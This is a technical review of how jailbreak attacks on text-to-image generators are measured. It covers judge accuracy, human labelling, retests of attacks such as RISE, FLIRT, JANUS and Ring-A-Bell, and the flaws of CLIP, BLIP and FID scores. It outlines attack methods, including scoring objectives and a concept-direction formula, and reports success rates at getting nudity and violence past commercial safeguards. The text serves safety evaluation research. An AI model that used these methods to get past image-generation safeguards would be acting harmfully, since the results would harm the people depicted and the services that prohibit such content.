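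Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, measured both for the judges that earlier studies had used. The authors work for White Circle, an AI security company, and RISE is the name of their automated attack. They compared the older judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, which they gave detailed criteria for each category. One test used 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, of which people had labelled 53 as explicit nudity. The counts below follow from the published rates:

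| Judge | Precision | Recall | Pictures flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 70% | 55 | 37 | 16 |
| InternVL2 (vision-language model) | 35% | 79% | 120 | 42 | 11 |
| Q16 | 27% | 57% | 111 | 30 | 23 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% | 11% | 24 | 6 | 47 |
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% | 6 | 4 | 49 |

For these 189 pictures, the success rate would be 3% according to NudeNet, 63% according to InternVL2 and 28% according to people. The 28% is higher than DALL·E 3's usual rate of producing nudity because the sample deliberately included many pictures that Gemini had scored highly. Gemini's total is almost right, but only because its 18 false alarms roughly cancel out the 16 violations it missed.

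Judges that work on one system can fail on another. On pictures from Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, NudeNet had a precision of 88% and a recall of 55%. On pictures from Google's Nano Banana 2, these fell to 17% and 5%. Precision tends to fall when violations are rarer, because more of the pictures being judged are harmless. The fall in recall suggests that violations that get past strong safeguards are less obvious. Kharlapenko and colleagues say in their introduction that NudeNet finds only 4–8% of violations on well-defended systems, but their results for such systems range from 5% to 24%.

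A researcher who uses a vision-language judge also has to choose a threshold. Gemini gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, and Kharlapenko and colleagues counted 0.7 or above as a violation. On a set of 582 pictures, people found explicit content in 37%. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it would flag about 60% of the pictures at a threshold of 0.5, 45% at 0.7 and 15% at 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 70% to 95% but cut recall from 84% to 39%. The choice of threshold can therefore change the ASR threefold, so a study needs to report both.

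Some vision-language models refuse to judge such pictures. GPT-4.1 refused 242 of the 582. If a study counted refusals as "not harmful", its reported success rate would fall for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### How people labelled the pictures

The precision and recall figures depend on the quality of the human labels. Members of the author team labelled about 1,300 pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes. Where the team collected repeated labels, three or four people judged each picture independently. They had little guidance and no detailed examples.

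They agreed moderately well about nudity and less well about everything else. The paper measures this with Fleiss' $\kappa$, which corrects for the agreement that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For nudity, $\kappa$ was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the system. On DALL·E 3 pictures, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hateful or dehumanising content.

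These numbers limit how well any judge can do. Gemini's precision for hateful content on DALL·E 3 was 47%, but some of its apparent false alarms are probably pictures that people disagree about. The paper's example is red liquid that might or might not be blood, depending on the objects around it. Because of this ambiguity, the paper compares attacks only on female nudity, which all the services consistently prohibit.

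The authors wrote the criteria for Gemini and revised them after studying its mistakes in small pilot runs. They finalized the criteria before making the comparisons they report, which reduces the risk of adjusting them to suit the results. But the people who designed the attack also labelled the pictures, and a security company benefits if commercial safeguards look weak. Counting borderline pictures as failures goes against that interest, since it lowers the attack's success rate. Labels from outside the company would be a better check for bias than either argument.

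### Earlier attacks under the new judge

Kharlapenko and colleagues reran earlier attacks and rescored the pictures with Gemini. Curiosity-driven red-teaming had a 100% success rate under the kind of judge used in its training, but 0% under Gemini. FGPI's successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts (73%) to 5 (6.7%). Both attacks learn from a judge's scores, so they can learn to produce pictures that the judge wrongly marks as prohibited.

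The two success rates reported for an attack called RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 use different units, since NudeNet's is per prompt and Gemini's is per request. The test used 33 starting prompts with 30 requests for each, or 990 in total. NudeNet counted successes for 17 of the 33 prompts (52%), while Gemini counted 3 pictures in the 990 requests (0.3%). The paper puts these figures side by side, which makes the success rate seem to fall by a factor of more than 170. But the three pictures must have come from one, two or three prompts, so Gemini's rate per prompt is between 3% and 9%. The fall from 52% is still large, but the factor is between about 6 and 17.

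Training the attacks with Gemini's scores instead improved their success rates. RPG-RT's rate rose from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures on DALL·E 3. Curiosity-driven red-teaming rose from 0% to 13% on a test system with a lenient filter, so the poor judge had been limiting it. With a strict filter on the same system, it still scored 0%, as did FGPI. Even a well-calibrated success rate applies only to the safeguards tested.

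Some attacks failed for reasons other than a bad judge. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt scored between 92% and 100% on open models, close to the rates their inventors had reported. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0% under both human review and their own judges, so their prompts didn't work on that system at the time of the test. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards since the original studies, and the authors themselves say that services often block prompts that used to work.

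The new versions of the attacks may also be weaker than the originals. Kharlapenko and colleagues call their reproductions "best effort". They had no released code for FGPI or *JANUS*, and they replaced the language model in PGJ because the original one now refuses the task. They tested RPG-RT with 33 prompts they chose themselves because its authors hadn't published the ten they used. The results are good evidence that earlier success rates don't carry over to current systems, but weaker evidence that the earlier studies were wrong about the systems they tested.

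### RISE on commercial systems

RISE uses a publicly available language model to develop general strategies for writing prompts, rather than rewriting one prompt at a time. In an initial search, it tries out strategies and keeps the ones that score well. It then stops changing the best strategies and uses them to write more prompts. Each prompt gets three pictures and counts as a success if at least one is a violation, so every RISE result is a best-of-3 ASR. The results for nudity were:

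| System | Stage | ASR, Gemini | ASR after human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Search | 11.84% | 5.16% |
| DALL·E 3 | Best strategies | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Search | 10.28% | 5.72% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Best strategies | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Search | 2.32% | 1.52% |
| GPT-Image-2 | Best strategies | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | Search | 46.10% | 40.1% |

On DALL·E 3, human review cut the success rate of the best strategies from 24.44% to 13.33%. For nearly half of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes, people considered none of the pictures explicit, even though Gemini was the best judge in the calibration test and had criteria written for the task. RISE's entire search is also aimed at pictures that Gemini scores highly, so it will tend to find some that Gemini overrates.

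The true rate could also be higher than 13.33%, because the reviewers seem to have checked only the pictures that Gemini flagged, and Gemini missed 30% of the explicit pictures in the DALL·E 3 calibration set. Sampling error adds an uncertainty of at least about 3 points either way, since the run with the best strategies used 1,500 requests, or at most 500 prompts.

The 13% figure is the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit picture out of three. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* both describe it as the share of attempts that succeeded. If every successful prompt had produced only one explicit picture, the per-image rate would be 4.4%. The 13% is for DALL·E 3, an older model, while the rate for GPT-Image-2 was 3.27%.

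For the other categories, the flagged pictures usually weren't all reviewed. Instead, Gemini's ASR was multiplied by its precision on a labelled sample. On Nano Banana 2, Gemini's uncorrected rates made graphic violence and self-injury look about equally easy to produce, at 54.9% and 50.5%. The corrected rates were 20.9% and 47.0%, because only 38% of the pictures Gemini flagged for violence were correctly flagged, compared with 93% for self-injury.

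This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the violations that Gemini missed. It is also approximate, because precision is calculated per picture and the ASR per prompt. For hateful content and suicide on the two newer systems, it relies on one person's labels.

### The October retests

White Circle ran RISE on new image models that OpenAI and Google released after the original tests. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which relies on a report by Startup Fortune, gives success rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2, and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. A prompt again counted as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the rules.

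The rates for the older models match the human-reviewed results in the paper. EURweb says the researchers used criteria "calibrated against human reviewers", which doesn't make clear whether people checked the new pictures. If they didn't, the fair comparison is with Gemini's rates for the older models. The increases would then be from 15.8% to 20.7% for Google and from 5.1% to 7.8% for OpenAI, both well short of doubling.

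White Circle has suggested two explanations for the increases, according to Watson. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. White Circle hasn't shown that either is right. The first would matter for control as well as safety, because a model that follows unusual instructions better might draw more of the scene the attacker describes.

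OpenAI's own tests point the other way, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, 1.04% of the adversarial prompts for sexual content led to a prohibited picture that a user would have seen, compared with 2.07% with ChatGPT Images 2.0. These percentages would fit two and four pictures from a set of 193 prompts.

Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while RISE keeps adapting its strategies to the system it is attacking. A new safeguard might stop most known prompts and still leave openings for an attacker who keeps searching. According to Infobae, Kharlapenko says researchers have no agreed minimum standards for measuring this kind of weakness. Denis Shilov, White Circle's founder, wants governments to require independent tests because the companies now publish results by their own standards. White Circle's results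 have the same limitation until someone outside the company repeats them.

### Whether the pictures matched the scenarios

RISE gives its prompt-writing language model a scenario, which is a short description of who is in the picture, what they are doing and where. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested how much this helps on an open image generator with OpenAI's moderation attached. Gemini classified 2.87% of the prompts as successful with scenarios, compared with 0.20% with only the general criterion for a violation. This was the largest difference made by any design choice in the study.

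No score in the study required the picture to match the scenario, so the results do not show that RISE has description-level control, meaning that it can produce the scenes it describes. Gemini received the criterion and the picture, and human labellers judged only how serious the violation was.

Scenarios may have helped simply by making the prompts more varied. Another test in the paper supports this explanation. When the program improved individual prompts directly instead of using the strategies, the prompts became much less varied and the success rate fell from 3.67% to 0.9%.

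While using its best strategies, RISE could also write new scenarios, guided by feedback on which earlier ones had scored well. An attacker who wants any prohibited picture can do the same, but one who wants the chef and the postman can't swap them for people who are easier to get past the filters. The 13.33% rate on DALL·E 3 may therefore overstate how often an attacker who wants a particular scene would get any prohibited picture, whether or not it shows that scene.

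The evidence for category-level control is better. Well-defended systems rarely produce nudity by accident, so a request for a different category would probably produce it much less than 13.33% of the time. The steering effect for nudity would then be close to the success rate. That estimate is less certain for categories that overlap, such as graphic violence and self-injury, because the same picture might count as either. The paper doesn't report how often a search aimed at one category produced the other.

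White Circle could estimate the steering effect for whole scenes using pictures it already has. A judge would compare each picture with its own scenario and with a scenario from a different prompt. The company plans to release its code and some of its criteria but is withholding the unsafe pictures, so outside researchers would have to generate their own.

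## How the match with a request is measured

Checking thousands of pictures against their requests by hand is slow, so researchers usually measure the match with a program. The measures compare different things, and each misses certain mistakes.

Two harmless requests, "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", help to tell the measures apart. The requests use the same words, and a correct picture of either contains both animals. A measure that can't distinguish them can't establish whether the chef or the postman threw the pie.

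### CLIP and BLIP scores

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, introduced a standard version of the CLIP score to grade computer-written captions for photographs. They put the words "A photo depicts" before the caption, encoded the caption and the picture with a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, and computed

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max\big(\cos(c,v),\,0\big)$$

where $c$ is the caption's vector and $v$ is the picture's. In practice the cosine ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1.

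The score is good at catching a wrong object. Hessel and colleagues tested it on 32,000 photographs, each with a correct caption and a copy of that caption in which one noun phrase was wrong, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

The CLIP score is much worse at detecting when the right objects are in the wrong relation. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that the score stays misleadingly high when a generator swaps the colours of two subjects, because everything the prompt mentions is still visible. Swapping the roles in a prompt about a dog chasing a cat is likely to cause the same problem. CLIP summarises each sentence in a single vector, and two sentences made of the same words tend to get similar vectors. To use invented numbers, a picture of a dog chasing a cat might have a cosine of 0.31 with the right sentence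 and 0.30 with the reversed one. A researcher could not tell from the 0.30 alone that the animals are in the wrong roles.

The score also leaves out details late in a long request, because the standard CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark with long prompts, uses a version called Long-CLIP for this reason.

BLIP, another vision-language model, uses cross-attention to relate the words to parts of the picture, and a classifier then estimates whether the text and picture match. CLIP instead encodes the two separately and compares them only at the end. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) reports both scores because CLIP often misses fine-grained mismatches. BLIP can still give the reversed chase a high score, and a low score doesn't show whether the cat is missing or running behind the dog.

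### Fréchet Inception Distance

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures. An image network called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features, and the program then calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the vectors in each set. For generated pictures $g$ and reference pictures $r$,

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

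A lower value means that the two sets are more alike.

The formula for FID doesn't include the requests, so FID can't show whether an individual image followed its request. If 500 people ask for a dog chasing a cat, 500 ask for a cat chasing a dog, and each group gets the other's pictures, the FID is the same as if everyone had received the right picture.

FID can show that an attack spoils the pictures or moves them as a group away from the reference set, so its meaning depends on that set. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, made theirs by running each original prompt ten times on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safety filters. A low FID in their study means that the attack's pictures resemble unfiltered ones overall. FID covers only successful pictures according to the main text, but all generated pictures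 according to the supplement. Counting only successes would penalise attacks that rarely succeed, because FID tends to be higher for small sets.

### Questions about the picture

A researcher can also ask a vision-language model whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. *BideDPO* (2025) asks for a yes or no and reports the percentage of yes answers. VQAScore, a widely used measure, is the probability the model assigns to "yes".

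Soft-TIFA, which *LogicVal* also tests, splits the prompt into several questions instead of asking one about the whole scene, and scores each by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose someone requests a dog chasing a cat and gets a cat chasing a dog. The scores might be 0.98 for "Is there a dog?", 0.98 for "Is there a cat?", 0.95 for "Is one animal chasing the other?" and 0.05 for "Is the dog doing the chasing?" Their ordinary average is 0.74, which makes the picture look mostly right. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.46, because a single low score reduces it sharply.

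This method misses whatever the questions leave out. Without the question about who is chasing, the reversed picture would score close to 1 on either average.

The model can also give wrong answers. *FineGRAIN* (2025) compared two automatic judges with human yes-or-no labels for pictures from five generators. VQAScore agreed with the human labels 57.7% of the time, not much better than a coin toss, and FineGRAIN's own judge agreed 67.4% of the time. That judge was nearly as good as people at checking the number of objects, but it disagreed with them on more than half of the pictures for surreal prompts. *KnowVis* (2026) used prompts that require factual knowledge to draw correctly. The correlation with human pass rates was at most 0.22 for CLIPScore and 0.25 for VQAScore, and CLIPScore's correlation was slightly negative for prompts about formal science.

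*WeGenBench*, *FineGRAIN* and *KnowVis* all report that the older scores are unreliable for detailed requests, although each proposes a replacement, which creates an incentive to choose cases in which the older scores fail.

### Human comparison

People can see which animal in a picture is chasing the other, so researchers use human ratings to test the other measures. But people disagree about whether a picture matches a request. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), which studied prompts about different cultures, agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.38 for the match with the prompt and 0.42 for the overall score. The best automatic measure reached 0.31 on the overall score.

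The choice of rater can also change how good an automatic score looks. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) compared CLIPScore with the ratings of four experts. The correlation was 0.25 for one expert and between 0.13 and 0.15 for the other three.

Human raters also miss errors that they don't have the knowledge to notice, such as a stranger's face where the attacker wanted his uncle's.

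### JANUS's CLIP scores

Zheng and colleagues compared *JANUS* with five earlier attacks. They wrote ten adversarial versions of each of 200 target prompts and scored the resulting pictures against the target prompts:

| Attack | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
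| QFA | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| PGJ | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| MMP-Attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

JANUS has the highest score on every system, by 0.03 to 0.05. A gap of that size can be important. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024), the paper that introduced MMP-Attack, tested harmless substitutions such as getting a picture of a bird from a prompt for a car. An object detector checked whether the new object was present and the old one absent. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, across 2,000 pictures per attack, the results were:

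| Attack | CLIP score | New object present, old one absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.0% |
| QF-Attack | 0.223 | 14.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 0.244 | 43.2% |
| MMP-Attack | 0.265 | 81.8% |

The CLIP score rises by only 0.065 while the success rate goes from zero to over 80%. The two measures also rank the attacks in the same order. An average CLIP score can therefore be useful for comparing attacks when the generator, targets and scoring method stay the same and the only question is which object appears.

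JANUS's comparison is harder to interpret because its averages appear to leave out blocked prompts, so they seem to cover different prompts for each attack. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, 94% of JANUS's prompts passed the text filter, compared with under 8% of MMA-Diffusion's. On DALL·E 3, only 11% of MMP-Attack's prompts passed, so its average could be no higher than 0.11 if blocked prompts counted as zeros, and the reported average is higher. MMP-Attack does score 0.00 on systems where none of its prompts passed, but this probably means that there was no picture to score.

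The scores also don't measure how many harmful pictures matched the request. JANUS reports an ASR of 3.39% on DALL·E 3, which is the share of prompts where at least one picture in eight passed the filters and a detector classified that picture as NSFW. (The true figure may be lower, because the paper defines the ASR as the product of two other rates, which comes to 1.6%, and its ablation study gives 1.39%.) The average score of 0.24 on that system probably comes mostly from harmless pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the ASR is 43.15%, the harmful pictures could match better or worse than the average of 0.37.

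### MacPrompt's BLIP comparison

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MacPrompt*, report an average BLIP score of 0.6953 for their attack, compared with 0.414 for MMP-Attack, and conclude that their pictures are much closer to the original requests. Their average covers six categories:

| Category | BLIP score |
|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9600 |
| Dog | 0.9572 |
| Bird | 0.6007 |
| Violence | 0.5893 |
| Sexual content | 0.5602 |
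| Car | 0.5047 |

The scores for cats and dogs raise the average considerably. Without them it would be 0.56, and the two categories that operators prohibit both score below 0.6. According to the paper's abstract, similarity with "the original harmful inputs" reaches 0.96, but the only 0.96 in the paper's similarity results is the score for cats.

MacPrompt may well preserve more of the request than MMP-Attack, but their scores of 0.6953 and 0.414 don't establish that. The MMP-Attack figure comes from its own paper and is for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ye and colleagues used version 2.1, for which that paper gives 0.429. The tasks also differed. MMP-Attack had to replace one object with another, and the score compared the result with a short phrase such as "a photo of bird". MacPrompt disguised the name of an object already in the prompt, and the score compared the result with the full original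 prompt. The five MMP-Attack categories were car, dog, person, bird and knife, so they included no cats or prohibited content.

### Why scores from different studies can't be ranked

Papers scale CLIP scores differently, so equally good matches can get different scores. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) explains that some papers multiply the cosine similarity by 2.5 and get scores around 0.75, while others don't scale it and get scores around 0.3. *BideDPO* multiplies it by 100. A cosine similarity of 0.30 could therefore be reported as 0.30, 0.75 or 30.

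A reader can undo the multiplication if the paper states it. JANUS's description of its metric doesn't mention any multiplication, so its score of 0.47 on Stable Diffusion XL is hard to interpret. If 0.47 is a raw cosine, it is above the range that Hessel and colleagues observed with ViT-B/32. If it is a rescaled score, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.19, about what MMP-Attack's paper measured for pictures of the wrong object.

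Other differences can't be undone. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, *BideDPO* uses the larger ViT-L/14 and *LogicVal* uses Long-CLIP, and these models give different cosines for the same picture and text. A short phrase and a detailed description of a scene can also get different scores with the same picture. Some studies compare two pictures instead. Ye and colleagues compared each attack picture with one from the original prompt, and the average CLIP similarity was 0.79 for sexual content and 0.80 for violence. These averages are far higher than JANUS's, but they aren't evidence of a better match, because two pictures usually have a higher cosine than a picture and a text.

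The score depends on the generator, even when the attack and the targets are the same. JANUS scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.23 on Midjourney. Midjourney's pictures might match the requests less well, its safeguards might remove requested content, or CLIP might give its style lower scores. Scoring both systems on the same harmless requests, which the safeguards should not affect, would help to separate these explanations.

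### Averages that cover only successes

Yang and colleagues calculated CLIP similarity for their attack, MIND, only on successful pictures, meaning those that a detector classified as unsafe. They tested 95 requests for sexual content under 16 conditions, which ranged from single filters to commercial systems. MIND used the language model Llama or Vicuna to write its prompts.

| Attack | ASR | CLIP similarity of successful pictures |
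|---|---|---|
| MIND, with Llama | 72.0% | 0.300 |
| MIND, with Vicuna | 71.5% | 0.305 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 47.4% | 0.335 |
| JailFuzzer | 21.1% | 0.302 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 19.9% | 0.238 |
| SneakyPrompt | 13.5% | 0.307 |
| MJA | 12.6% | 0.297 |
| DACA | 7.5% | 0.329 |

DACA has a higher average similarity than MIND, but its average comes from about 114 successes out of 1,520 attempts, compared with about 1,095 for MIND with Llama. Yang and colleagues argue that the earlier attacks succeed on "smaller, easier subsets" of the requests, which gives them a "favorable bias". This is selection bias, because each attack's average includes only the requests on which it succeeded.

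The explanation is plausible, but it also excuses MIND's lower score, and the table isn't enough to confirm it. Ring-A-Bell succeeds on a fairly small subset and has the lowest similarity, while MMA-Diffusion has the highest similarity despite succeeding on nearly half its attempts. A fairer test would compare two attacks only on the requests where both succeeded.

A hypothetical test shows how large the bias can be. The test runs two attacks on the same 100 requests for pictures of food fights. Half are easy requests for people throwing food in a named place, and half are hard requests that specify who throws what at whom.

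| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests that return a food fight | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Easy requests that return the requested food fight | 16 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Hard requests that return a food fight | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Hard requests that return the requested food fight | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Match among successful pictures | 16 of 20 (80%) | 54 of 80 (67.5%) |
| Match over all attempts | 16 of 100 (16%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

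A larger share of attack A's successful pictures match the request, but only because attack A never succeeds on a hard request. On easy requests, 85% of attack B's successful pictures match, compared with 80% of attack A's. An attacker who wants a particular scene would be more than three times as likely to get it with attack B as with attack A.

### Harmful text inside pictures

Some image generators can now draw a whole paragraph of readable text, for instance on a whiteboard or a letter. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that put harmful text in a harmless-looking scene. An attempt counts as successful only if the text is both harmful and relevant to the original request, so the attack success rate (ASR) already takes into account whether the text matches the request.

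The judge is GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. It first extracts the text from the picture, then compares that text with the original request to check whether it meets both criteria. Text is easier to check than a scene because a sentence such as "the dog chased the cat" states who did what, and a person can compare the extracted words with the picture.

Three volunteers who had no part in designing the attack judged a random subset of the pictures by the same criteria. GPT-4o agreed with their majority vote in 92.5% of cases, and Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85. These figures imply that 50% agreement would be expected by chance, so the high agreement isn't just the result of nearly all the pictures falling into one class. The paper doesn't give the size of the subset. With 40 pictures, the true agreement could plausibly be between 80% and 97%, and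 with 200, between 88% and 95%. The paper also doesn't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another.

Ying and colleagues tested seven generators with 150 harmful requests from two existing datasets. Their attack succeeded 65.6% of the time, averaged over the generators and datasets. Rates ranged from 42% on GPT Image 1 to 91% on HunyuanImage 3.0. Undisguised requests succeeded about 26% of the time on average, so the attack raised the success rate by roughly 39 percentage points.

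This measure also has gaps. GPT-4o might silently correct misspelt or half-legible words while extracting them, which would make the picture seem more useful than it is. Text can also be relevant without being accurate. A recipe that leaves out the eggs is still relevant to a request for a custard pie recipe, and harmful instructions with a missing step could pass in the same way. The attacker also controls only the topic of the text, since the generator produces the exact wording.

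### Harmful and matching, over all attempts

To measure control over prohibited content, a study has to judge harm and match on the same picture and divide by all attempts:

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H_i\,M_i$$

$N$ is the number of attempts. $H_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ returns a prohibited picture, and $M_i$ is 1 if that picture shows what the attacker requested. Both are 0 if the system returns nothing, so a blocked request still counts as an attempt and lowers the rate.

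Separate rates for harm and match aren't enough to calculate $J$. If 60% of attempts return a harmful picture and 50% return a matching one, the share that does both could be anything from 10% to 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives 30%, which is correct only if harm and match are independent. They often aren't, because a safeguard that removes the prohibited content may leave the rest of the scene intact.

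Yang and colleagues report a version of this joint measure as a stricter test of MIND. A picture counts as a success only if it is unsafe and has a CLIP similarity of at least 0.26 with the original request. MIND's success rate with Vicuna against Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance method by Schramowski and colleagues, fell from 55.8% (53 requests) to 47.4% (45 requests). Its rate with Llama on Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70.5% to 57.9%. Across the paper's 16 comparisons, the stricter rule removed between 2% and 24% of the successes.

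The average similarity usually rose as the success rate fell. Against Safe Latent Diffusion with Vicuna, it rose from 0.300 to 0.311 because the eight pictures that no longer counted had low scores. On Stable Diffusion XL with Llama, it fell from 0.317 to 0.314. Removing only low-scoring pictures can't lower an average, so these last two figures must come from different runs or contain an error.

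Passing a CLIP score threshold of 0.26 is also weak evidence of control over a scene. The threshold can remove pictures of the wrong subject, but if the request was for the chef to throw the pie at the postman, a picture of the postman throwing it at the chef would probably pass. $M_i$ should depend on questions about who does what and where for description-level control, and on a comparison with a reference picture for instance-level control. The judge should also check that the harm shown is the harm requested.

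The study also has to define an attempt. MIND's success rates are per request, and it used an average of 14 queries per request on Stable Diffusion XL, so its rate per query would be much lower. With either unit, $J$ is evidence of control only if a scene appears more often when the attacker requests it than when the attacker requests a different one. The steering effect measures this difference.

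## What different attacks try to achieve

Most automated attacks write a prompt, score the result and use the score to choose the next prompt. The score is usually something easy to compute, such as a classifier's harm score or the similarity between two encodings, and rarely $J$, the share of attempts that produce a harmful image matching the attacker's request. Anything the score doesn't measure can change during the search. Suppose an attack starts from a request for a chef throwing a pie at a postman in a library. If it scores only how much of a food fight the picture shows, it may end up with schoolchildren throwing spaghetti in a canteen.

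The attacks in this section date from 2023 and 2024, and their success rates apply to the systems of that time. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran two of them, SneakyPrompt and Perception-Guided Jailbreak, on DALL·E 3, neither succeeded once. The objectives are still in use, however. RISE, for example, searches for pictures with a high harm score, as FLIRT did in 2023.

### Rewarding harm alone

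Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, had a language model write prompts for an image generator. The language model imitates a short list of example prompts, which people wrote at the start. Two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, check the picture from each new prompt. If they flag it, the program puts the new prompt on the list in place of an old one, provided that this raises the list's total score:

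$$\text{Score}(X)=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\big[N(x_l)+Q(x_l)\big]$$

$X$ is the list of $m$ prompts, and $x_l$ is one of them. $N(x_l)$ and $Q(x_l)$ are the probabilities, according to NudeNet and Q16, that the image generated from $x_l$ is unsafe.

The formula has no term for what was requested, so if the chef and the postman score 1.2 and the spaghetti scores 1.5, the spaghetti replaces them. The formula also doesn't specify a category of content, because nudity and other inappropriate content both raise the total.

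The main test used Stable Diffusion 1.4, alone and with four strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance method by Schramowski and colleagues. A prompt counted as successful if either classifier flagged its picture. The results are averages over three starting lists, with 1,000 rounds for each:

| Safeguard | Attack success rate | Share of prompts that were unique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 57.1% |
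| Weak guidance | 79.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium guidance | 90.8% | 30.8% |
| Strong guidance | 84.6% | 38.1% |
| Maximum guidance | 41.0% | 88.8% |

An earlier method without the feedback loop succeeded 33.6% of the time with no safeguard and 14.1% with maximum guidance.

The attack unexpectedly did better against medium guidance than against no safeguard. Repetition is a likely reason, since fewer than a third of the prompts in that test were unique. Mehrabi and colleagues explain that once the language model has an effective prompt, it keeps producing the same or similar prompts, and each repeat counts as another success. In a further test with a different language model, BLOOM, the success rate against weak guidance was 86.6%, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique, or about 39 in 1,000 rounds.

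FLIRT can add other weighted terms to its score. A term for variety reduced the repetition but also lowered the success rate. On the unguided model, a term favoring harmless-looking prompts cut the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7%, but success fell from 93.2% to 53.6%. FLIRT has no term for how well an image matches a request, and the variety term doesn't replace one, because a varied set of images may not include any that the attacker wants.

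In one version of FLIRT, each successful prompt replaces the oldest example in the list, so the human-written examples soon disappear. Mehrabi and colleagues warn that later prompts may then diverge from the initial intent. A second version replaces only the most recent addition, which keeps most of the original examples. Against strong guidance, the first version succeeded 67.3% of the time and the second 38.8%. The first version also repeated itself far more, so the gap isn't clear evidence that giving up the original intent makes an attack easier.

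To check whether classifier errors mattered, the researchers flipped some of the classifiers' labels at random. With 20% of the labels flipped, the attack still succeeded 77.6% of the time. Systematic errors are harder to handle than random ones, because if a classifier consistently overrates one kind of harmless picture, the search can find that kind and keep producing it, as Kharlapenko and colleagues later saw with other attacks.

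FLIRT's results can show at most that a search can find prompts whose pictures these two classifiers flag. They can't show that the output matches a picture the attacker asked for, because the attacker never specifies one.

### Adding a concept to the request

A concept can correspond to a direction in the space of text encodings. To find the direction from sun to snow, one can encode "a street in the snow" and "a street in the sun" and subtract the second encoding from the first. One can then do the same for a garden, a harbour and many other places, and average the differences. The details of each place tend to cancel out, so the average points roughly from sun to snow.

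Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, used this idea to test whether concept removal had really removed a concept. They calculated the direction from $N$ pairs of prompts:

$$\hat c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[E(a_i)-E(b_i)\big]$$

$E$ is the text encoder, $a_i$ is a prompt that contains the concept, and $b_i$ is a similar prompt without it. The attack then looks for an adversarial prompt $p_{adv}$ whose encoding is as close as possible to the encoding of the original prompt $p_t$ plus some of the concept:

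$$\min_{p_{adv}}\ \big\lVert E(p_{adv})-\big(E(p_t)+\eta\,\hat c\big)\big\rVert^2$$

The number $\eta$ sets how much of the concept to add. The attacker needs only a text encoder and can do all of this without contacting the target system.

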